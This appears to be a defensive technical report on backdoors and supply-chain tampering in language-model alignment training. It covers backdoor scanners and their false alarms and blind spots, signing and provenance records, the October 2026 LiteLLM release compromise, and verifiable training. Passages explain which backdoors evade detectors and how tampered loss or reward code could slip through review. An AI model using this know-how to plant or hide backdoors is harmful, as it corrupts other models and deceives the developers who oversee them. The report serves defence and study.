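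The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents about it. The same tool gave little or no advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the stronger of two methods. Access to a model's internal calculations helped in some cases, but one tool meant to make the models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

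These figures are generous because the agent had ten guesses. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. But Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model in late 2026, and a stronger one would probably find more. A newer method, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), worked on all seven AuditBench models in its test. The researchers had chosen those seven from 13 because each showed its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to bring it out.

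### Scanners for backdoors

Automatic scanners look for signs of a backdoor without a long investigation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then ranks pieces of that text by how strongly they affect the model's attention and output. The user does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that partial or misspelled triggers often activate the backdoor too, which makes the search easier.

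Other detectors use different evidence. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights and sets its alarm threshold using models known to be clean. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and needs no access to the weights. The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors prompts once the model is in use.

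| Method | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Changes in weights | All 50 backdoored models | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Answers fed back as prompts | Triggers in 23 of 1,067 attempts | 2 of 1,185 attempts |
| Monitoring during use | 93% to 100% of backdoor uses | Under 1% of ordinary prompts |

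*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports good figures for Microsoft's scanner, but they cover only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft also warns that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply.

The weight-based detector's two false alarms came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed the problem. But developers often change their training settings, and another change might need another correction.

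Feeding answers back to the model finds a backdoor trigger in about 2% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would find a trigger in a backdoored model about 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean one about 16% of the time. These rates are averages, and results vary widely between models. For Llama 3.2, the method found one real trigger in 190 attempts on the backdoored version and two false ones in 193 attempts on the clean version.

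Monitoring during use gave near-perfect detection on five models trained by reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. Of these tests, this was the closest to alignment training. But real attacks would be rare. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The actual rate was lower, but still far too high for people to investigate each alarm.

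### Weaker backdoors and false resemblances

The broadest evaluation of detectors was TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies whose final report was *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Competing teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5.

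Four teams' detectors scored 1.0 on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker who reaches many users may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only occasionally. A shared library could give an attacker that reach.

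One of the winning detectors, BAIT, looks for a fixed sentence that a model has learned to produce. It had an average AUC of 0.98 in a test on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests gives BAIT no fixed sentence to find, because the harmful answer depends on the request.

Clean models also have behaviours that look like backdoors. The TrojAI teams found that models learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that these caused false alarms. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so. The instruction works rather like a trigger but is harmless. The essay argues that defenders therefore need to know which behaviour they are looking for.

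Even with that knowledge, the search is difficult. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 possible triggers by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list. Three methods that built triggers from scratch never found the real one. They instead produced general-purpose text for getting around a model's safety rules.

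Some detectors need clean models for comparison. If a developer trained those models with the same compromised library, the models could share the fault, and the detector would treat it as normal. Most of these detectors were also developed on models fine-tuned with poisoned examples. A scanner that searches for memorised examples might find less if the attacker tampered with the reward instead, because the policy learns from its own answers and may never see any of the attacker's text.

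### Small shifts that look like ordinary variation

A broad but small change can also go unnoticed, because training the same model twice gives different results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

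Evaluation adds its own variation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was greatest on small mathematics tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by more than three points.

Asking more questions and repeating tests reduces the noise from evaluation, but not the differences between training runs. In the project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), those differences were about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. Identical training can also leave models with different weaknesses, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates. A new failure on a single prompt is therefore poor evidence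 of tampering.

A standard approximation shows how many training runs a developer would need to detect a small shift:

runs with each version of the software ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the size of the shift. This number of runs gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the share of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, and tampering adds 2 points. The developer would need 36 runs with the suspect library and 36 with a trusted one. A shift of 6 points would need only about four runs with each. Nobody would train a large model 72 times for this purpose. A developer could do it with a small model, but the tampering might affect small and large models differently.

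Organisations could detect a small shift more easily by combining their results. If 40 of them each measured a two-point rise after the same update, the pattern would be clear even if each rise looked like noise on its own. They would have to run comparable tests before and after the update and share the results, but they often change their data, models and settings when they install the update.

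### Model checks in place of software checks

If the developer has a trustworthy model for comparison, tests of the finished model can catch much of the large, general damage that software checks would catch. For narrow backdoors and slight shifts, these tests are useful alongside software checks but can't replace them. Microsoft recommends its scanner only as one part of a wider defence, and Reese and colleagues advise combining model tests with checks on where models and data came from.

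A clean scan rules out some kinds of backdoor better than others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 backdoored models, or about 12%. If it performed equally well here and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.12%. But if the attacker had used a kind that the scanner flags no more often than it flags clean models, the chance would still be 1%. The developer can't know which figure applies, because the attacker chooses the backdoor.

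A scanner also needs software to load and run the model. If that software includes the compromised package, the scan's result may be wrong, so the developer should run the scan on a separate installation with different package versions.

If a scan finds a backdoor, the developer still has to work out whether it came from the data, the starting checkpoint, the reward model or the library. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem, so the developer might have to retrain the model with different software.

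## What signatures and provenance records prove

A scan of the finished model can miss a narrow backdoor, so developers also need to control which files enter a training run. Hashes, signatures and provenance records can show that a file is the one somebody approved, or that it came from the expected person or build system. They can't show whether the code calculates the loss correctly or which outputs a reward model has learned to score highly.

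### Pinning versions and waiting

By default, a package installer fetches the newest version that fits a project's requirements, so two people who install the same training library a day apart may get different code. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the hash of each file. The installer stops if a download doesn't match its listed hash. With SHA-256, the usual hash function, an attacker would need about 2^256 attempts to produce a different file with the same hash, far more than all the world's computers could make.

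A version number alone gives weaker protection than a version number with a hash, because a tampered internal copy of the registry could supply a different file under the same number. PyPI warns that the output of pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, is not a secure lock file because it records only names and versions.

Pinning also limits how often a bad release can reach a team. On 21 October 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 103 minutes. An automated system that installed the newest version 100 times a day would have fetched it about seven times on average (100 × 103 / 1,440). A team that updated its lock file once a month, at a time unrelated to the attack, would have had about a 0.2% chance of updating during those 103 minutes. But the same team would almost certainly have picked up the DeepSpeed optimizer bug, which lasted a year and a half.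 The lock file would then have preserved the bug until the team's next update, because pinning protects a team only if the file was sound when somebody recorded its hash.

A waiting period before adopting a new release relies on someone else to examine the release and report any problem in time. The wait itself proves nothing about the file. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default, so it need not delay urgent repairs.

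### Signing with a key or an identity

A traditional signature depends on a pair of keys. The developer keeps one private and publishes the other. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. Users have to trust that the developer kept the private key safe, often for years, and that the public key they have is really the developer's.

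Getting the right public key can be hard. After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM's developers began signing their system images. The example command in LiteLLM's instructions fetched the public key from the project's own GitHub repository. Anyone who took over that repository could have replaced the key, and a user without an earlier copy would not have known.

A registry can also sign every file it distributes, which protects users against a tampered copy on another server. But Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a legitimate one. The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, so their signatures also identify the builder. PyPI accepts files from anyone with an account, and the uploader may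 have built them on a laptop.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with an identity. The signer, often an automated release pipeline, gets proof of its identity from a provider such as GitHub. Sigstore checks the proof and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the identity to a new key. The signer signs the file, discards the key, and records the signature in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, and maintainers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

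The user must check that the signature belongs to the expected identity. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name, so software that accepts any identity offers almost no protection. Sigstore also cannot distinguish the owner of an account from someone who has taken it over. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was a genuine maintainer of XZ Utils.

### What PyPI records about a release

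Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity proof for uploads. Maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow (a file of automated instructions) may publish their package. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues an upload credential that expires within minutes. If stolen, this credential is usable for much less time than the old token that let attackers back into Ultralytics.

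Attestations let users check the origin of a published release. Nesbitt distinguishes PyPI's publish attestation, which records the trusted publisher that uploaded a file, from SLSA build provenance, which records the source repository, commit and build workflow. A missing attestation can also be a warning sign. The malicious mistralai release of May 2026 bypassed the company's trusted publisher, so a user who accepted only uploads from the usual workflow would have rejected it.

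Few people looked for these records while they were hard to find. In November 2026 PyPI added a security tab with provenance warnings to its package pages (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, worked with PyPI on the design and describes it in *Clearer Security Signals* (2026). The tab helps someone who is choosing a package by hand. On a training machine that installs hundreds of packages unattended, software has to check the attestations, and it can't do so for packages that have none, such as verl 0.9.1.

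Trusted publishing largely prevents attacks that use stolen upload tokens, such as the March attack on LiteLLM, as long as the project revokes its old tokens. But Nesbitt warns that the workflow's identity becomes the publishing credential, so an attacker who controls the workflow can publish malware with genuine attestations.

### SLSA levels and bills of materials

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far users can trust a record of how somebody built a file.

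| Build level | Requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a provenance record | Anyone who can replace the file can probably forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Hostile code in a build may be able to interfere with the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from them | The service will faithfully build malicious source code |

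Level 3 makes it much harder for one build to tamper with another, but users still have to trust the build service. The SolarWinds intruders compromised the build system itself. At XZ Utils, a provenance requirement could have drawn attention to a release archive with contents that did not come from the repository. Jia Tan might then have put all the malicious code in the repository, where it was more likely to be discovered. A level 3 build of DeepSpeed made while the optimizer bug was present would still have contained the bug, along with an accurate record of the commit it was built from.

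SLSA has since added separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree on each change. This helps against a single dishonest maintainer or stolen account, as long as the two approving accounts belong to different people.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product, usually in one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. It doesn't show whether those components are safe. It is mainly useful after somebody discovers a problem. A laboratory with a bill for every training run could have searched for PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 and found the affected models in minutes, provided that the bills recorded the packages and versions installed on the machines, not just the project's stated requirements.

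The table shows how each defence applies to the three entry points for an attack on alignment training.

| Defence | Compromised dependency | Malicious commit to the training library | Altered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | Keeps out new releases until the next update | Keeps out the change until the next update | Detects a file that someone replaced after pinning |
| Waiting period | Works if somebody exposes the release in time | Works only if somebody recognises the fault in time | Works only if somebody tests the weights in time |
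| Signature with a long-lived key | Exposes files from anyone without the key | No help, because the project signs the result | Exposes files from anyone without the publisher's key |
| Sigstore signature | Exposes files signed under the wrong identity | No help, because the identity is correct | Exposes files signed under the wrong identity |
| Trusted publishing and attestations | Expose uploads from outside the usual workflow | No help, because the usual workflow publishes it | Not applicable, as PyPI handles packages |
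| SLSA build provenance | Exposes a build from the wrong source or builder | Identifies the commit for later investigation | Useful only if the publisher records training in the same way |
| Bill of materials | Helps to find affected runs afterwards | Helps to find affected runs afterwards | Helps afterwards if it lists models |

Signatures and provenance records protect mainly against outsiders who replace a file. A malicious commit that passes review becomes part of the official source code, so the next release will carry genuine signatures and attestations.

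### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM had adopted several of these defences before attackers compromised it in October 2026, for the second time that year. After the first attack, in March, which used a stolen PyPI token, the developers introduced trusted publishing, a separate repository for releases and signed system images, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of their first report on the October attack. According to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*, the aim was to let users verify for themselves that a release came from LiteLLM, even if somebody had stolen the project's registry credentials.

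*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the developers' final account, traces the October attack to a different mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The developers quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key. The platform held an unrestricted GitHub access token from the organisation owner's account.

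On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the token. GitHub treats this kind of token as having passed two-factor login, so it did not ask for further confirmation before sensitive changes. With the owner's access, the attacker stole more secrets from the automated build system, including tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found evidence that workflows had stolen secrets 11 days before the malicious release, which fits the developers' date.

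The attacker then tried to make the release repository build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of its code. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off. The remaining safeguard was that a release started by an engineer normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that they could publish fixes more often. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

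The relaxed rule made the attack less conspicuous, but the attack would probably have succeeded without it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the restriction anyway. In their first report, the developers said the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls", a description Martin repeats. The later account suggests the controls were not very independent, since the owner of one GitHub organisation could override them.

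According to LiteLLM, the release pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Park's summary gives the times for each registry on 21 October.

| Registry | Online (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's registry for system images | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub, another registry for system images | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

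The security company Upwind reported the problem first. LiteLLM's developers learned of it shortly before 13:00 and froze the PyPI release within about half an hour. Docker Hub took longer because they had to wake the people with access to it.

The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin. He found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. At the normal March rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed about 175,000 times in 103 minutes, so roughly 28% of installs would have fetched the malicious version, compared with 46% in March. The share may have fallen because more users pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, but its normal traffic may also have changed, and Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently.

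The March reforms failed in October because they protected the route from the pipeline to the user, and the attacker controlled the pipeline itself. Trusted publishing left no PyPI token to steal, but the attacker did not need one. The image signature was valid because LiteLLM's own system had signed the image.

Afterwards, the developers locked their public registries, removed almost everyone from the GitHub organisation and began revoking every token connected to their internal systems. They replaced the image signing key on 23 October and announced on 15 November that they had switched to Sigstore signing without a stored key. LiteLLM has also announced a private registry, through which organisations will receive fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public. This is meant to stop attackers from learning about a vulnerability from its fix. But while a fix stays private, outsiders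 cannot compare the package with public source code.

### Whether users could have caught it

A comparison with the public source code would have exposed the malicious release. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the package did not match the version's tag on GitHub and that no public commit contained the malicious additions. However, an earlier, legitimate release also differed slightly from the repository, so a user who rejected every mismatch would have rejected that release too. Someone would have had to read the differences and judge which ones mattered.

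By 4 December, LiteLLM was giving users a command that checked the identity of a system image's builder. The command, copied in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes*, required a signature from the release workflow in the project's release repository. This new check would very likely have accepted the malicious image in October, because the attacker had altered that repository and used its workflow. The switch to Sigstore removes the danger of a stolen signing key, but this attack did not depend on one.

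Whether checking the source would have exposed the attack depends on what the provenance record contained. LiteLLM's pipeline ran in one repository and fetched the package's code from another. A record that listed only the release repository would have looked normal. If it had also listed the repository and commit of the fetched code, a user who knew where LiteLLM's code belonged could have spotted the substitution. After March, the developers had planned to add SLSA provenance so that users could verify that a release came from them, but to catch an attack like this one, users also needed to verify that the release came from the right code.

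Users could have protected themselves more simply by pinning an earlier version by hash or by waiting three days to update. Those who ran the system image under a label such as "latest", which developers move from one release to the next, could have received the malicious image without choosing to update.

The attacker had owner-level access for 11 days and wanted credentials. Someone with the same access to a training library might have wanted to make a small change to the loss or the reward instead. Wang observes that several engineers' identities let the attacker hide changes behind normal-looking proposals and approvals. If such a change had entered LiteLLM's main source code, Singh's comparison would have found nothing. Somebody would have had to notice the change in the code or in its effect on a model.

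### Signing models

Developers can sign checkpoints much as they sign packages. In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a model signing tool it had worked on with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, using Sigstore or a conventional key. The user's copy of the tool recalculates the hashes and reports any file that differs. The signature also covers configuration files and code stored beside the weights, which can be as dangerous as the weights.

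A signature gives evidence of who approved a model's files, which pinning the model to a specific commit does not. This evidence matters most at the first download. If an attacker stole the publisher's Hugging Face account but not the identity that signs its models, a replaced reward model would fail the signature check.

Publishers have adopted signing unevenly. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models later that year. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits but does not require it. Signatures are useless if nobody checks them. Nguyen, Le and Babar found no signature checks among the common ways that projects used flagged models, although their sample may have missed more careful developers.

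The position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) argues that open models carry serious supply chain risks. For example, an attacker could replace a model with malware, or a publisher could train one on poisoned data or with a vulnerable version of a training framework. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of the datasets they used. Users could then learn something about how a model was made, which they couldn't learn from a signature on the weights alone.

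A proof about the dataset would not cover what the training library does to the data. If a library reversed some of the labels, as in Entezami and Naseh's experiment, any true statement about the original dataset would remain true. The publisher could then sign the corrupted reward model in good faith, and every later check of that signature would succeed.

Even an honest publisher using uncompromised software can sign a bad reward model. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model did at least as well as the clean one on ordinary comparisons, so a publisher who had unknowingly used poisoned data would have seen no reason to withhold a signature. The signature would show who released the model and that nobody had changed it since, but not who judged the answers, whether anyone had tampered with those judgements, or which version of the training library had processed them.

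A more useful record for a reward model would identify the preference data, the starting model, the training library and all its dependencies, each by hash. Developers could then search for every reward model trained with, for example, a faulty release of DeepSpeed, which nobody can do now. If the publisher wrote the record, users would have to trust the publisher. A hosted training service could create and sign the record instead, as a SLSA build service does for packages. Users would then have better evidence of which code ran, but not of whether it was correct.

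*Conjunctive Poisoning* (2026) adds that an attacker can tamper with the wrapper around a model's weights without changing the weights, so a signature on the weights alone would stay valid. OpenSSF's tool reduces this problem by covering the whole folder, but it doesn't cover scripts and prompt templates that a developer keeps elsewhere.

### What guidance and law require

The main official guidance in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It recommends that developers verify the integrity and origin of outside models and software, keep provenance records for the components of each release, and confirm the integrity of training, fine-tuning and alignment data before use. Including alignment data is useful because poisoned comparisons can corrupt a reward model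 even when its code is sound and its signatures are valid. The guidance is voluntary and does not prescribe a particular SLSA level or signing system.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also choose outside components carefully, including open-source ones, and draw up a machine-readable bill of materials.

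The act requires the bill of materials to cover only top-level dependencies. The malicious code in the event-stream attack was one layer down, in flatmap-stream, so a minimal bill of materials for a product that used event-stream could have omitted it. The act also exempts open-source developers who do not sell their work, sets lighter duties for the foundations that support them, and mostly leaves out services that people use only online. A company could therefore train a model with a volunteer-run library and offer the model through a website without having to produce a bill of materials for the training run under the act.

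## Reproducible builds and repeatable training

Users who rely on a provenance record have to trust the service that signed it, unless they rebuild the package and compare the files. Developers could in principle check a model the same way, by repeating its training and comparing the weights. Rebuilding packages is already routine in much of the Linux world, but repeating a training run exactly is slow and still rare.

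### Rebuilding a package from its source

Even without tampering, two builds of the same source code often produce different files, because build tools record the time, the folder name or the order in which they processed their inputs. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who follows the same instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Debian and other Linux distributions have worked on this for more than a decade, and most of Debian's packages are now reproducible.

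Reproducible builds are useful because several organisations can build the same package on their own machines and publish the hashes. If an attacker compromises one build system, as the SolarWinds hackers did, the file it produces will not match the others. Users don't have to trust any particular builder, as long as at least one is honest and somebody investigates the mismatch. Google's OSS Rebuild project, which started in 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other registries and compares the results with the published versions, ignoring harmless differences such as file compression. Nobody could have rebuilt the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, because no public source code matched them.

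A match between a rebuilt package and the published one shows only that the published package came from the source. If a reviewer approved a malicious commit to TRL, every honest builder would produce the same malicious package, just as rebuilding XZ Utils from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

### Compilers that hide malicious code

Ken Thompson described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and developers often use a compiler to build its own next version. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept a secret password. The second recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both additions into the new compiler. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes the additions from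 the source.

After that, the source code of both programs is clean, but each new compiler still contains the trap. Independent rebuilding would not reveal the trap if all the builders used the same compiler, because they would all get the same compromised login program.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for Thompson's trap in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. The tester uses a second, unrelated compiler to build the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and its build is reproducible, the final file should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, because compilers with the same source code produced both. If the suspect compiler contains the trap, the files will differ, unless the second compiler contains the same trap. Wheeler used the test successfully on GCC, a widely used free compiler.

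### Python packages with GPU code

TRL and OpenRLHF consist almost entirely of Python files, which need no compiling. Rebuilding them is easy, and a reviewer can read any differences directly.

The layers below are harder to check. PyTorch and vLLM distribute compiled code for GPUs. This code can take hours to build, and the result depends on the exact versions of many tools. Some distributors build PyTorch from source, but with different settings, so their files do not match the official ones. Nobody appears to publish regular bit-for-bit checks of the official GPU versions of PyTorch or vLLM. DeepSpeed normally compiles its GPU code on the user's machine, so there is no official compiled file to compare with.

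Even a perfect rebuild of PyTorch would not include the code for some of its most important calculations. PyTorch passes much of its matrix multiplication to Nvidia's libraries, which Nvidia publishes only in compiled form. Nvidia's GPU compiler is also closed. The free compiler Clang can do part of its work but relies on a closed Nvidia tool for the final step, so outsiders can't fully apply Wheeler's test. Users therefore have to trust Nvidia's tools without an independent check, though this does not suggest that the tools are malicious.

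### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Computers store most fractions with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order of addition can change a sum. In the standard 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Training usually relies on less precise formats such as BF16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. A GPU also splits a long sum into many parts and adds them in an order that suits its design. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four terms: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct total is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0 because the small terms are lost when added to the large ones.

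These errors are usually tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Reinforcement learning can magnify them further, because if rounding changes one token in an answer, the rest of the answer and its reward may change too.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility across different hardware. PyTorch has a setting for determinism, but two kinds of GPU can still produce different results. They may even generate different random numbers from the same seed.

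Training libraries are often nondeterministic too. Hu, Huang and colleagues report in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* that two verl runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves. One reason is that vLLM's results can depend on which other requests it processes at the same time. An optional mode in verl fixes this but typically reduces speed by 10% to 30%. The slowdown is much larger with a reward model, which has to score one answer at a time in this mode. The mode doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because tool running times vary between runs. verl's documentation recommends it only for debugging, testing and research.

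### When the training and generation engines disagree

In most reinforcement learning libraries, the training engine recalculates the probability of each token that the generation engine produced, and many methods, including GRPO, use the ratio

probability in the training engine / probability in the generation engine

The ratio should be 1 until the policy changes. If it rises above 1.2 for a token that training encourages, or falls below 0.8 for one that training discourages, GRPO normally ignores that token. This limit, called clipping, keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

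In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Hugging Face developers Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) found that rounding alone could prevent a model from learning a simple task. The reward was higher for shorter answers, so the model only had to learn to stop immediately. With TRL's default precision, a model with 0.6 billion parameters failed to learn this in 100 steps. The training engine used a 32-bit format, while vLLM, which generated the answers, used BF16.

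If the two engines' log-probabilities for a token differ by 0.25, the ratio is e^0.25, or about 1.28. GRPO can then ignore the token for exceeding its limit on the ratio, even though the policy has not changed. Dirhoussi and colleagues estimate that rounding pushed roughly 18% of tokens past this limit. Training worked when both engines used the same number format, and also when the developers made the limit too wide to matter. It also worked with a learning rate ten times higher, so the mismatch would not have stopped every run.

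Neither engine was faulty on its own, so an update that changed the default format in only one of them could disrupt training even if its developers had tested that engine thoroughly. Here the reward failed to improve, which was easy to notice because the task was simple. On a harder task, a developer might have blamed the model or the data.

### Matching the two engines bit for bit

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which the two engines agreed exactly. The developers trained Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics problems, with TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, as the training engine. They checked every operation that the engines use to calculate probabilities and copied vLLM's versions into TorchTitan where necessary. The measured divergence between the engines was exactly zero throughout. Over 100 steps, the model reached a higher reward than in a run without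 matching, but training was 2.4 times slower.

Later versions are faster. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a version in which both engines use the same model definition. Compiling it cut a ten-step test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 446 seconds to 70. The baseline was the project's own uncompiled code, so the test does not show how much time the exact agreement adds.

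*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) makes that comparison on a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters. Nearly eliminating the mismatch made each step 25% slower, and the reward did not improve meaningfully over 50 steps. The benefit may depend heavily on the run. Jiang also cites a report from the company Fireworks in which the reward of a GLM-5.2 run collapsed at around step 20, while a run with matched engines remained stable.

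Matching the two engines by sharing code between them has a drawback for the supply chain, because it removes a crude check that each provides on the other. When their code is separate, a wrong probability in one engine may show up as a mismatch.

### Checking someone else's training run

Research on verifying training mostly concerns a customer who pays another company to train a model and wants evidence that the company followed instructions. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer save checkpoints and record which data it used between them. A verifier then reruns some segments between checkpoints. Because hardware adds noise, the verifier accepts any result close enough to the saved weights.

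That tolerance proved to be a serious weakness. If it is too strict, honest trainers fail, and if it is too loose, false records pass. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later work found false proofs that took little computation to generate. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises a model. Some of these critics had also worked on the original proposal.

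Newer methods try to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates with extra precision and rounds the result after each operation. Two GPUs can still occasionally round the same number in opposite directions, so the trainer records its choice when a number is close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor follows it. The final weights matched exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, and the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. However, the auditor repeats the whole run, so checking a large model takes a lot of compute.

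*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has several companies run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step where they disagree, and repeats only that operation. This works if at least one company is honest. A cryptographic proof of correct training would not need an honest company, but *Verde* estimates that it would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

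Donaghy and colleagues pretrained a model called Open-1B using the same group's software, RepOps, which fixes the order of every addition. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Volunteers can rerun individual steps on Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers or ordinary processors and should get identical results. Training took nearly 28 days on 48 GPUs, at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary PyTorch.

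*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a program that records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns about 1% of the updates during training. In the paper's tests, it almost always detected undeclared changes to the data that were large enough for effective poisoning. The program runs on the trainer's own machine, and the method assumes that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour.

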